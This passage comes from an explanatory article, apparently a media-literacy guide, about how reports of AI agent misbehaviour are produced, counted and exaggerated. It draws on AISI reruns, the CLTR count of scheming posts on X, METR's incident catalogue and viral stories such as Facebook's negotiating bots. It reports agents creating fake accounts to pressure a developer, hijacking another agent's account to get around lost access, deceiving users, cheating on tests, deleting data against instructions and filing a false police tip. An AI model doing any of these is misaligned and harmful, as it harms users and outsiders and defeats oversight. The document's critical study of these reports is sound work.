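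The automatic replies may also have affected the rate. In those ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission to take a particular action in 82% of runs. Nobody was there to answer, so the software always replied, "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement". The model treated this as approval in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the message was probably automatic. In a cropped screenshot, that exchange would look like a human authorizing an attack. The rate might well have been lower if someone had answered "no".

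Some models also hit the limit on how much text they could handle. Opus 4.8 reasoned at such length that this happened in 153 of its 200 runs, and Järviniemi and colleagues think its rate of the behavior could be higher in longer tests. That makes the gap between 60% and 8% harder to interpret.

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have a rate of 0% in the table, but their written reasoning differed. When Opus 5.5 held back, its reasoning mostly mentioned that an attack would be harmful or out of bounds. GPT-5.5's reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles, so its rate might rise where an attack is easier. The zero for Opus 5.5 is therefore more reassuring, at least if the written reasoning reflects what drove the behavior.

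Mythos 5 suggested in only 2% of runs that someone might be testing its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend). Anthropic's newer models raised this possibility much more often, so they may have behaved well because they thought someone was checking. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement. AISI says it can't confidently credit the training.

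The 32% figure for GPT-6 Astra might instead overstate what it would do on the real internet. In 89% of runs it correctly stated that the results of its commands were fabricated, so some of its attacks may reflect a belief that nobody could get hurt. But Mythos 5 also wrote in July that its target was simulated, when the target was a real person. A model's statement that it is in a simulation is therefore a weak reason to disregard its behavior.

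AISI's work is a good model for following up a viral story, though few people have the resources to repeat it. AISI started with a documented run, reran it hundreds of times, changing one thing at a time, and then tested other situations and other models. It also published the number of runs behind each rate. An ordinary operator with a strange transcript could do a smaller version by restarting the agent 30 times from the same point and posting all 30 results.

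### The dispute over anecdotes and rare cases

Some researchers think the study of AI misbehavior has relied too heavily on striking stories. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, another AISI paper, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. They argue that the ape research attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too much on anecdote and lacked a strong theory, and they urge people who study scheming to avoid the same mistakes.

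In a famous case, the chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan and made the signs for "water" and "bird". Admirers thought she had invented a compound word, but skeptics replied that she might have named the water and then the bird. To decide between these explanations, we would need to know how often she put two signs together and how often the combination made no sense, but the anecdote includes neither number.

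One reason to take single incidents seriously is that one solid case proves that a behavior can occur, however many runs pass without it. Another is that even rare behaviors recur at scale. A behavior that occurs once in a million requests will occur about a thousand times in a billion, and companies whose models have hundreds of millions of users can reach a billion requests quickly.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones and colleagues, 2025), which appeared before the paper on chimpanzees, presents a way to anticipate such cases and explains why small tests miss rare behavior. Some prompts are far more likely than others to produce it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one prompt in 1,000 has a 10% chance of triggering the behavior and the rest have almost none. A company that tries 1,000 typical prompts once each will include about one of the dangerous ones and will probably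 see nothing wrong. A million prompts from users would include about 1,000 dangerous ones and produce about 100 cases.

One method is to estimate the probability of the behavior for each test prompt, instead of just recording whether it happened. Researchers then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows as they add prompts, and project that growth to a much larger number of prompts. Unlike collecting anecdotes, this method measures the conditions that produce rare cases.

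The two sides are mostly defending different claims. Summerfield and colleagues are right that a handful of stories can't establish that agents tend to scheme, or that a particular model has a settled wish to deceive. The reply is right that a documented case can be rare and still be real, and that its rarity doesn't mean it won't recur. Calling a report that an agent created fake accounts "just an anecdote" doesn't refute it, and posting another screenshot doesn't show how often agents do this.

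A single case proves only that the behavior in the record occurred, but captions tend to describe the motive instead. For example, a log can establish that Mythos 5 created fake accounts to put pressure on a developer. Whether that was scheming depends on why the model did it. Järviniemi and colleagues think a bias toward finishing the assigned task is the likelier explanation, though they call their evidence for it relatively indirect.

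How much a low rate matters also depends on how much damage one case can do. If an agent does something once in a million runs, a billion runs will produce about a thousand cases. A thousand gloomy poems about the agent's memory would hardly bother anyone, but a thousand attempts to slip malicious code into software that other people rely on would be a serious problem.

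## Reading statistics built from shared screenshots

A single screenshot reveals little about how often agents misbehave. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, collected and counted hundreds of them with funding from AISI. Its paper *Scheming in the wild*, by Shaffer Shane and colleagues, reports 698 incidents that people posted on X between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026, and a monthly count that rose almost fivefold. One fake screenshot would barely change a count this large, but the count includes only incidents that somebody thought were worth posting.

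### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The researchers searched X for posts that mentioned AI, included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation, and contained a word suggesting scheming or alarm, such as "sabotage", "delete" or "wtf". They then narrowed the results in three steps.

| Stage | How it worked | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Keyword search on X | 3,391,950 posts |
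| First screen | A cheap language model discarded posts that clearly had nothing to do with scheming | 183,420 posts |
| Scoring | A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the evidence in each post from 0 to 9, and the researchers kept scores of 5 or more | 895 posts |
| Deduplication | The researchers merged posts about the same event | 698 incidents |

The first screen's instructions were to let borderline posts through, so most of the 183,420 posts are false alarms. The study's abstract nevertheless calls the posts "transcripts".

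To score 5, a post had to include clear evidence of misalignment (acting against the user's wishes), covertness (hiding something from the user) or both, and an innocent explanation had to be less plausible. But a 5 also meant that the evidence was partial, the behavior was minor, or there were some doubts about credibility. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, and one, the agent that attacked a software maintainer, scored 8. A cutoff of 6 would have left 182 incidents, and a cutoff of 7 would have left 30. The published trend includes every incident that scored 5 or more, although the scoring instructions listed 7 to 9 as the scores that should reliably indicate trends.

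The researchers call these 698 incidents "scheming-related", a much wider category than scheming, so "698 cases of AI scheming" misstates their finding. By their definition, scheming requires both misalignment and covertness, but an agent that openly deletes the wrong folder can count as scheming-related. They also write that scheming is difficult to establish conclusively in any individual case.

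### Four ways an incident could be misleading

Shaffer Shane and colleagues list four risks to authenticity and a response to each:

1. The transcript may be a fake. They relied on the scoring model's checks for jokes, scams and implausible evidence.
2. The screenshot may be real but the user's account of it false or exaggerated. The model had to mark down posts with unclear context, and those where the user's own prompting might explain the behavior.
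3. The agent may have made an ordinary mistake. When in doubt, the model had to assume that it had.
4. The behavior may come from an experiment. The model labeled such cases and the researchers removed them, though they call this sorting imperfect.

All four responses rely on a language model's reading of the post. The researchers also looked into the background of some cases themselves, and they suggest contacting the people who posted if a use of the data requires more certainty. The model recorded the type of evidence in each post, so the Centre could report how many of the 698 incidents rest on share links and how many on screenshots, which are far easier to fake.

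In the 52-post comparison between nine language models and two human reviewers, the researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. The two reviewers scored 0.70 with each other, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.77 with their consensus, the highest of the nine models. This doesn't show that the model is a better judge than a person, because the consensus was usually the average of two scores, which is steadier than either score alone and so easier to agree with. The top model of nine on only 52 posts also probably had some luck.

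A more serious limitation is that the researchers chose the 52 posts to include examples of every behavior they were looking for. In the real collection, fewer than one screened post in 200 scored 5 or more. If the model wrongly gave a 5 to one in every 400 worthless posts, it would have accepted about 460 of them, roughly half of the 895. A test on 52 posts is far too small to detect such a rare error. A better check would be to draw 50 of the 895 posts at random and ask the people who wrote them for logs. The count could also be too low, because the model was told to choose the lower score when uncertain and may have rejected some true reports.

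### Counting one story twice

Deduplication made a big difference. One story, about an OpenClaw agent that deleted a user's emails while she told it to stop, accounts for 112 of the 895 posts. The software first grouped posts with similar wording, then merged groups that named the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days, if their wording overlapped a little. A final review covered every group of three or more posts. The study describes this review as manual but lists Claude Opus 4.6 as software used for it, so it is unclear how much of it a person did.

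The review corrected some mistakes. For example, the software had merged six separate cases of Claude deleting data into one. But the review also seems to have introduced some errors. The appendix counts five posts about Replit, a coding tool, as five incidents, though its descriptions show that two concern the same deleted database, two concern the same wiped codebase, and the fifth is a round-up of mishaps with several companies' agents. The database deletion also appears to be one that made the news in July 2025, three months before the study period began. These errors are small, and they can't explain the rise, because all five posts date from before the final month.

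### The fivefold rise

The first 32 days of the study period contain 65 incidents and the last 32 days contain 319, an increase from about 2 a day to about 10. The study's statistical tests confirm that an increase this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the tests can't show whether agents misbehaved more often or people reported misbehavior more often.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared the rise in incidents with two baselines. Posts that passed the first screen rose 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449, and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. Incidents grew much faster, from about 0.2% to 0.6% of screened posts. The researchers are right in their narrow conclusion that general growth in talk about AI doesn't explain the increase.

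The baselines control for changes that affect all alarmed posts about AI equally, such as more activity on X or a gloomier public mood, but not for a shift from chatbots to agents. Chatbot users can complain about invented facts, but only people who have given an agent access to files can report that it deleted them. More than 99% of the screened posts scored below 5, so the larger baseline mostly tracks posts that contain no credible incident.

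An example with invented numbers shows how the count can rise fivefold while agents behave exactly as before.

| | First month | Last month |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sessions | 2,000,000 | 6,000,000 |
| Share that go badly wrong | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Sessions that go badly wrong | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Share of those that users post with a convincing screenshot | 3% | 5% |
| Incidents in the count | 60 | 300 |
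| Other alarmed posts about AI | 31,000 | 53,000 |
| Incidents as a share of all these posts | 0.2% | 0.6% |

Three times as many sessions and a modest change in posting habits produce the whole increase, and the last row matches the study's figures. The count would still rise fivefold if agents had become twice as reliable and people had run 12 million sessions in the last month.

### Data that would separate the explanations

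Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that wider use of agents, more capable models or changes in reporting could have caused the increase, and that they have no figures for the interactions in which nothing went wrong. They call for more work on the causes, and each of these explanations can be tested.

| Explanation | Data that would test it |
|---|---|
| People ran more agents | Monthly sessions for each product, from the developers |
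| OpenClaw arrived and gave many hobbyists an agent with broad access | The same trend with OpenClaw left out |
| Viral stories encouraged others to post | The date of each event as well as of each post, to see whether older events surface after a big story |
| Posts contained better evidence | October and March posts, rescored for the behavior alone |
| Agents misbehaved more often | Many runs of the same tasks on the models that people used in October and in March |

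The Centre could test the OpenClaw explanation with data it already has, because the scoring model recorded which AI each post was about. Better evidence deserves particular attention because it directly raises a post's score under the scoring rules. If a user learns to screenshot the agent's whole command history instead of one line, a post that would have scored 4 can score 5 even though the agent hasn't changed.

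More recent figures make a steady worsening look less likely. The Centre now publishes a running count called the Loss of Control Observatory. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), it recorded 158 incidents in June and 306 in July. The rate had fallen from a peak of 10.5 a day in March to about 5 in June, so July's near-doubling to about 10 only brought it back to roughly the March level. It then reached a new high of 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August.

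People probably didn't halve their use of agents between March and June. Perhaps enthusiasm for OpenClaw faded, users got bored of posting about deleted files, or newer models actually behaved better for a while. The summer's news about agents attacking outsiders during security tests may then have prompted more users to post.

### The comparison with drug reactions

Shaffer Shane and colleagues defend their method by arguing that imperfect reports can still be useful. They compare it to the Yellow Card scheme, through which doctors and patients in the UK report suspected side effects of medicines. Regulators learn from these reports even though nobody can guarantee that every one is reliable. The researchers argue that incident reports can likewise suggest hypotheses, help track trends, inform policy through credible individual cases and reveal spikes that need investigation.

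Shared screenshots are comparable to reports of drug side effects, and drug safety specialists have had decades to learn the limits of such reports. Most side effects go unreported, and the share that people report differs from drug to drug, so the number of reports doesn't give a rate. Publicity about a drug leads to many more reports about it. Reports about a new drug also often rise for the first year or two and then decline, even though the drug hasn't changed. Specialists call this the Weber effect, though later research didn't find it for every drug. OpenClaw's popularity in early 2026 followed by a quieter June would fit the same pattern.

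Regulators therefore treat a cluster of reports as a sign of a possible problem, and then look for the effect in medical records, where they know how many patients took the drug. They can also compare the share of each drug's reports that describe a particular side effect, without knowing how many people take each drug. If liver damage makes up 10% of the reports about one drug and 1% of those about similar drugs, that is worth investigating. The Centre could likewise compare the share of reports about each coding agent that involve deletions, although one viral story about deletions could distort that comparison too.

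The comparison supports using the data to find new kinds of failure and to decide which spikes to investigate. It gives much weaker support for reading the trend as a change in how agents behave. Yellow Cards also go privately to a regulator that can ask the sender for more details, whereas a post on X may bring its author attention.

### Two opposite misreadings of the count

Detailed published criticism of the study is hard to find. Bordoloi, a columnist writing for the technology company Sify, divides 698 by the roughly 180,000 screened posts, gets 0.39%, and infers that AI shows no scheming behavior 99.61% of the time. But a keyword search and a loose filter had selected those posts for sounding alarming, so 0.39% isn't a rate for any kind of AI use. He notices this and argues that the rate in ordinary use must be even lower. That may well be true, but the study's data can't prove it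 because nobody knows how many incidents went unposted.

Bordoloi proposes studying a random sample of the general chats of about 100 users instead. Random sampling would avoid the selection problem, but the sample would have to be far larger. If none of the 100 users had an incident, then by the rule of three, the problem could still affect 3% of users. Bordoloi makes a stronger point when he objects that "scheming" implies an intention that the evidence rarely shows. But he goes too far in attributing all 698 cases to failures of capability or permissions, an explanation he hasn't checked either.

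Shaffer Shane and colleagues make a related mistake when they write that the true rate is "almost certainly higher than our data suggests". Without a denominator, they can't estimate a rate from their data. It is reasonable to think the true *number* of incidents is higher, because many people who see an agent misbehave never post about it, and professional developers often can't share their transcripts.

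The study also cites the paper on chimpanzees by Summerfield and colleagues, which criticized the field's heavy reliance on anecdote. Collecting cases from ordinary use answers the complaint that experiments coax models into misbehaving, but adding up anecdotes doesn't remove the selection that produced them. The study is strongest on claims that don't depend on a rate. For example, it describes an agent that lost its access to Discord and took over another agent's account to keep posting. If that report is accurate, it shows that this can happen outside a laboratory.

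### Catalogues from evaluators and companies

Researchers can also collect incidents from tests and company documents, where the evidence is often better. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against the user's intention. Eighteen come from METR's own evaluations and 24 from public documents, and companies shared the other two anonymously. METR has its own transcripts for the 18 and excludes tests designed to provoke misbehavior.

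But METR's catalogue also has selection effects. The 18 cases are the ones METR found most interesting among more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating. Of all 44 incidents, 25 (57%) involve both overreach (going beyond the task) and deception. This doesn't show that 57% of agents that overreach also deceive, because a lie makes a case more interesting and so more likely to be listed.

Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's large share reflects how much it publishes, and a company that published nothing would have no cases in the count. Among Anthropic's models, Mythos Preview has 13 incidents and Opus 4.6 has one, but this difference may only reflect how much the company wrote about each. METR acknowledges most of this and warns that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or didn't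 catch.

The size of a count depends heavily on who is collecting. The AI Incident Database, which relies largely on news reports, added 148 incidents of all kinds from May to July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). The Observatory recorded about twice that many in July alone, from one social network. In September, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behavior (cited in Parekh, 2026, *AI*). These numbers are compatible because each covers a different set of events.

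Only the developers can supply most of the missing denominators. OpenAI announced a framework for reporting misalignment that same month, along with six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). Such reports would help most if they gave, for each incident, the number of runs the company searched to find it.

### How the numbers changed in the retelling

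Many news reports presented the rising count of posts as a rising rate of misbehavior. Common Dreams wrote that AI models were scheming against users "nearly five times as often" as in October, and TechCentral.ie's *UK research reveals how AI chatbots are increasingly ignoring human instructions* (2026) described a "fivefold increase in misconduct". The study's abstract made this reading easy because it reports an increase in "real-world incidents" without mentioning that reporting habits might have changed.

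Some reports also misdescribed the 183,420 screened posts. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*, describes an analysis of 180,000 transcripts of user interactions with AI, which sounds like a sample of ordinary use, and says that the Centre found misalignment to be "widespread". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Systems Show Rising Tendency to Ignore Instructions, Study Finds* gives the figure as "over 18,000", probably because a digit was lost. Dividing 698 by that number would give a result ten times too high, and treating the result as a rate would be a mistake even with the correct figure. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins attributed the findings to AISI as well as the Centre, though AISI only funded the work.

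News coverage also left out details that made individual cases less striking. Common Dreams compared Google's Gemini to "a jealous partner" because of its written reasoning about a rival AI, but omitted the study's note that the user had apparently prompted Gemini to adopt a mocking tone. It did mention that most of the deceptions were low-stakes.

Retellings of the August update kept different caveats:

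- InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026) explained that the figures depend on how widely people use AI tools and how willing they are to post about problems. This is the caveat that readers most need.
- A Royal Australian Air Force training page kept only the caveat that makes the problem look bigger, namely that partial reporting suggests a higher true scale.
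- The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) mentioned that the count relies on posts on X, but then mixed in incidents that OpenAI and AISI had disclosed, so a reader could easily take those for part of the 300.
- Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) assigned more than 1,600 incidents to 2026 alone. IT之家 did the same in its headline, but its text gives 1,664 simply as the total up to 9 August. That total probably includes the incidents from late 2025.

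The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects AI incidents from the news. Shaffer Shane and colleagues had argued that such collections miss most scheming-related incidents because few of them make the news. Their study did make the news, so the monitor recorded it as an incident. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* lists 15 articles about the study, with AI-generated explanations of how the monitor classified each one. Although all 15 covered the same research, the monitor classed 14 as reports of actual harm and one as a report of possible future harm, with the explanation that "no direct harm has been reported".

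The August update then became a second entry in the OECD monitor, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). The entry's AI-generated explanation lists "injury to persons via cyberattacks" among the harms, but according to IT之家, the Centre had said that most of the incidents caused no major harm. Anyone who counts the monitor's entries to see whether AI incidents are increasing will count two news stories about the Centre's statistics as two more incidents.

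## Comparing the news story with its source

Readers who compared the news reports with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's study could see that it had counted posts on X, not incidents of misconduct. Readers can check most news about AI agents the same way, because nearly every story is based on one paper, blog post, talk or transcript.

1. Collect the versions. Follow each story's links, and search for a distinctive phrase with the date range set to before the story took off.
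2. Put them in order of date and find the earliest. Also find the one by the people who did the work, which may be a different document.
3. Copy out the sentence in each version that makes the main claim.
4. Mark what each version added, dropped or strengthened.

The easiest way to see whether a news story has strengthened its source's claim is to place both versions on a scale. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) rated health claims on seven levels in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*. Saying that drinking wine "is associated with" cancer is low on their scale, "might increase" the risk is higher, and "increases" the risk is at the top. A rough scale for agents, from weakest to strongest, would be "an agent could do this", "an agent did this in a simulation", "an agent did this" and "agents do this".

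Four changes are common enough to check for. A news story may report a test as a real event, present something the agent was instructed to do as its own choice, treat one run as how "the AI" behaves in general, or describe a researcher's change of setup as an emergency shutdown. It may also include quotations that nobody said, as happened in coverage of the agent that attacked a software maintainer.

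### Facebook's negotiating chatbots

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) describes the experiment behind the "Facebook shuts down robots" headlines. Two chatbots had to divide five to seven items, which were books, hats and balls. Each bot had its own private values for the items, and both scored zero if they recorded different deals. The bots first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. Then they practiced with other bots, and this training made them more likely to use wording that had led to a high score.

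That practice caused the drift from English. Suppose both bots are learning, and one happens to repeat a word three times while the other happens to take this as a request for three items. They reach a deal and score as well as they would have in English, because the score includes no reward for using English. The training then strengthens the habit in both.

The researchers wanted bots that could negotiate with people, so they let only one bot learn and had it practice with a fixed model that imitated humans. The learning bot then had to write messages that this partner could handle. After every four rounds of practice, they also trained it for one round on the human conversations. The paper explains the fixed partner in one sentence, saying that updating both bots "led to divergence from human language", and mentions no alarm or shutdown.

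BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, traced most of the story's spread. It went from Facebook's blog to The Atlantic and the design site Co.Design, then to the websites Inquisitr and Tech Times, and from there to the Indian news agency IANS. British newspapers were running it that same week.

| Date in 2017 | Version | What it added or strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| 14 June | Facebook's blog post | The bots "developed their own language for negotiating" |
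| 16 June | The research paper | Nothing: it has only the "divergence from human language" |
| June | The Atlantic | The drift becomes the main story, "a remarkable glimpse at the future of language" |
| 14 July | Co.Design | A programming "mistake", and the question "Should We Stop It?" |
| 29–30 July | Inquisitr, then Tech Times | In Inquisitr, a comparison with Skynet, the murderous computer network in the Terminator films |
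| 30 July–1 August | IANS, The Independent, The Telegraph and others | Facebook shuts the bots down |

Facebook itself made the claim about a new language, in a blog post that came out two days before the paper and put the point more strongly than the paper did. The Atlantic's reporter said she had built her story on "a buried line" in the report (quoted in Poetry Foundation, 2017).

The shutdown story seems to have come from an ambiguous sentence. Slashdot's *Facebook's AI Keeps Inventing Languages That Humans Can't Understand* quotes Co.Design as writing that researchers realized their bots were "chattering in a new language", and "Then they stopped it." In the full article, "stopped it" meant that Facebook had made the bots go back to English, but someone who read only the opening could easily think that Facebook had shut them down.

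Mike Lewis, the paper's first author, told Snopes that there was "no panic" and that the project had not ended. He said the team had stopped the experiments in which the bots misused English, then changed the method. "Shut down" was partly true, since researchers stop a program whenever they want to change it. The retellings added fear as the motive and made a routine adjustment sound like the end of the project.

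They also left out a result that arguably deserved more attention. Lewis and colleagues found that their bots sometimes pretended to want an item that was worthless to them, so that they could later "compromise" by giving it up. Nobody had programmed this tactic. Axios' early report, *Facebook unveils a chatbot that can bluff and negotiate*, put the bluffing in its headline and noted that the bots used grammatical English, but six weeks later the headlines were about gibberish.

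Other journalists did some of the best work on the story. The Drum's *BBC debunks spate of runaway AI scare stories in the media* (2017) credits the BBC's Chris Baraniuk with looking into the British headlines, all of which went back to the June blog post. Snopes asked a researcher what had happened. BOOM contacted Co.Design's writer, Mark Wilson, who agreed that Facebook had only reprogrammed the bots. BOOM also found that IANS had placed the incident just after a public quarrel between Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg in late July. That made the story more dramatic, but Facebook had published the research in June.

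Debunkers make mistakes too, so their articles belong in the list of versions. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) said that the researchers had found and fixed "a software bug". The paper describes no bug. The software did what its scoring rule rewarded, which didn't include using English. The Register also called the bots' messages nonsense, but Lewis told Snopes that the bots had "in some sense" a simple language. Dhruv Batra, another of the researchers, told Co.Design that a bot might, for example, say "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item.

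In BOOM's careful timeline, the bots' garbled dialogue first appears on 14 July. But Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* (2017), a linguists' blog post that takes its title from that dialogue, already had readers' comments on 20 June. Searching for an earlier version is worthwhile even after a fact-checker has checked the story.

### The US Air Force drone

In the drone story, the error was already in the earliest published version. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London in May 2023. Gizmodo Australia reproduces the society's summary of his talk. In the summary, a simulated drone earned points for destroying missile sites, but a human operator could forbid a strike. The drone killed the operator for getting in the way. When the trainers took away points for killing the operator,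 it destroyed the communication tower the operator used to send it orders.

Snippets of the summary then spread on Twitter, according to Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023). Vice and other outlets reported the story, and Vice listed its later changes to its article with the time of each.

| Date in 2023 | Version | Main claim |
|---|---|---|
| 23–24 May | Hamilton's talk | Known to most readers only through the summary |
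| Before 1 June | The society's summary | "One simulated test" went this way; Hamilton: "We were training it in simulation" |
| 1 June | Vice's headline | "AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test" |
| 1 June, 8:37 p.m. | Vice's first update | Quotation marks around "Kills", and a note that no real person died |
| 2 June, 12:55 a.m. | Vice's second update | The Air Force denies running any such simulation |
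| 2 June, 7:30 a.m. | Vice's third update | Hamilton "misspoke", and the test was a "thought experiment" |

The headlines stayed fairly close to the summary. Channel 4 shows several of them side by side. Insider's headline, which said the drone "tried to attack" its operator, was milder than the summary. Fox News changed the communication tower to a "control tower", an error that Channel 4 repeats. A reader who compared Vice's headline with the summary would have found the headline basically accurate, even though the story was false.

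Comparing versions can reveal only what changed after the earliest document. Checking that document requires asking who ran the test, when, with what software, and whether there is a report of it. The summary's account of the test included none of this information, which was a reason for caution. Insider got an answer from the Air Force soon after the story broke, and Vice got the society's statement that Hamilton had misspoken. Both outlets had published the false story, but their reporting also helped establish that it was false.

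The Air Force's spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, said that Hamilton's remarks were "taken out of context", while Hamilton said that he had misspoken. His explanation fits the summary better, because it's hard to see what context would turn "We trained the system" into a hypothetical. But the summary might have left out a sentence in which he introduced the scenario as imaginary, which a recording of the talk would show.

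Channel 4 weighed the evidence well. It acknowledged that it couldn't see the military's internal documents, and concluded that there was no evidence of such a simulation and strong evidence against one. That doesn't mean an AI system would never behave like this. Hamilton still called the outcome "plausible". His thought experiment isn't evidence for that, but METR has caught real agents cheating in its tests, which supports the general worry about systems that chase points.

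### How newer stories change

Retellings of the Gibberlink video made an instruction look like a choice. In the video, two voice agents on a phone call switch from English to chirps. *Gibberlink*, a forum post that quotes the project's description, includes the developers' rule that each agent should call a sound-transmission tool once it realized that the other party was an AI and that party had agreed to switch. In the post on X that helped the video spread, the agents "realize they're both AI and switch to a superior audio signal". That wording is defensible, but it omits the rule. NewsX then wrote of a "secret mode" that left human listeners baffled.

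The Emergence World simulation is an example of one run being reported as "the AI". *Emergence World* (2026) describes five simulated towns, each with ten agents and the same starting rules, that ran for up to 15 days. According to *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), four of the towns each ran on a different model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini), and the fifth ran on a mixture. The agents could punch, intimidate, steal and set fire to buildings.

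- The Claude town recorded no crimes and kept all ten agents.
- The Grok town saw violence and arson, and lost everyone within four days.
- The Gemini town kept all ten agents despite sustained conflict.
- The GPT-5-mini town lost everyone with little violence.
- The mixed town kept three agents.

*Researchers Left AI Agents In A Simulation Without Supervision* (Yetman, 2026) seems to be about this experiment. According to its summary, some models created stable homes while others "burned it all to the ground". A reader could easily conclude that Grok burns towns down and Claude doesn't.

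Each model ran only one town. The ten agents in a town react to one another, so they don't count as ten separate trials, and an early fire could cause everything that follows. If towns run by either model had a 50% chance of collapse, one run of each would still produce a Grok collapse and a Claude survival a quarter of the time. The Claude town had no crime, which does suggest a real difference, since its ten agents had many chances to commit crimes. Repeated runs would be needed to measure how large the difference is and how often a Grok town collapses.

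The generalization was already in the research paper, which concludes that identical rules and starting conditions "produce qualitatively different societies" and labels each society with the name of a model family. *Guardrails Between Agents*, a later paper by other researchers, helpfully gives the exact versions. Grok 4.1 Fast is one of several Grok models, but "Grok" in a headline covers all of them.

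The arson in these towns was a command in a simulation, though "burned it all to the ground" makes it sound more like an event. But actions taken during a test can also have real effects. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude AI Submitted Fake Murder Tip to Philadelphia Police During Test* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted made-up information about an unsolved murder while acting on a real website during an internal test. A false tip can waste detectives' time even if it was sent during a test. The fake accounts that Mythos 5 created in AISI's exercise also put pressure on a real developer. For any story about a test, it helps to check separately whether the situation was invented and whether the actions could affect anyone outside the test.

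### Where exaggeration enters

People often blame journalists for exaggerated science news. Sumner and colleagues tested whether that blame is deserved, using 462 press releases about health research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011. They compared each release with its research paper and with any news stories about it, 668 in all, and counted a claim as exaggerated if it went beyond the paper.

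| Type of exaggeration | Press releases that exaggerated | News stories that exaggerated after an exaggerated release | News stories that exaggerated after other releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Claiming a cause when the study found only a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Applying results from animals, cells or simulations to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

For claims about causes, 92 news stories followed an exaggerated press release and 169 followed one that wasn't exaggerated. By the percentages in the table, about 75 stories in the first group and about 30 in the second were exaggerated. So roughly 70% of the exaggerated stories followed an exaggerated release, and journalists or their editors probably introduced the exaggeration in many of the others.

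Sumner and colleagues also express the difference as an odds ratio. Odds compare how often something happens with how often it doesn't, so 81% corresponds to odds of about 4.3 to 1, and 18% to about 0.2 to 1. The ratio between them is about 20. But 81% is only four and a half times 18%, so a news story that said exaggeration was "20 times as likely" after an exaggerated release would overstate the difference.

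Exaggerated press releases didn't clearly get more coverage. Among releases about correlations, 57% of the exaggerated ones made the news, compared with 50% of the others, a gap that chance could explain. The gaps for the other two types were similar and in the same direction, so a small benefit is possible. Caveats didn't seem to reduce coverage, though few releases contained any.

The study was observational, so it can't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news. A press officer and a journalist might independently overstate the same tempting result. The papers themselves may also have contained exaggeration, which the method would miss. Sumner and colleagues put most of the responsibility on the scientists, since universities rarely issue a release without their approval.

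Members of the same group later applied the method to releases from 2014 and 2015 in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019). Another follow-up, *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020), found that press releases overstated causation less often after the first study came out. The timing alone can't show that the study caused the improvement, but it suggests that press offices can change their habits.

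The percentages from health research may not carry over to AI, but AI stories also seem to pick up exaggeration early. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) counted sensational words in the abstracts of papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The rate rose from 1.10 per 100 words in 2015 to 1.69 in 2024. A word count can't show whether a claim is false, because some of the results may have deserved stronger words. But a journalist who faithfully paraphrases an abstract from 2024 will probably write a more sensational story than one who paraphrased an abstract from 2015.

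AI companies also write about their own work for the public. Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher, complained to The Register in 2017 that corporate labs were publishing articles with "the look and feel of journalism" but little skepticism. Facebook's blog post on the negotiating bots fits his complaint only in part. It introduced the phrase about the bots' "own language", but it also explained why the researchers had prevented the drift. The claim of a shutdown came entirely from later retellings. Researchers could apply Sumner and colleagues' method to AI by comparing papers with the companies' blog posts and the resulting news.

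### How an old story comes back

When the Moltbook posts about secret languages spread in early 2026, Batra felt he was watching "that same movie" again. He told Kahn that people were now hearing "an echo of an echo of an echo", because the models' training data had no doubt included coverage of his 2017 experiment.

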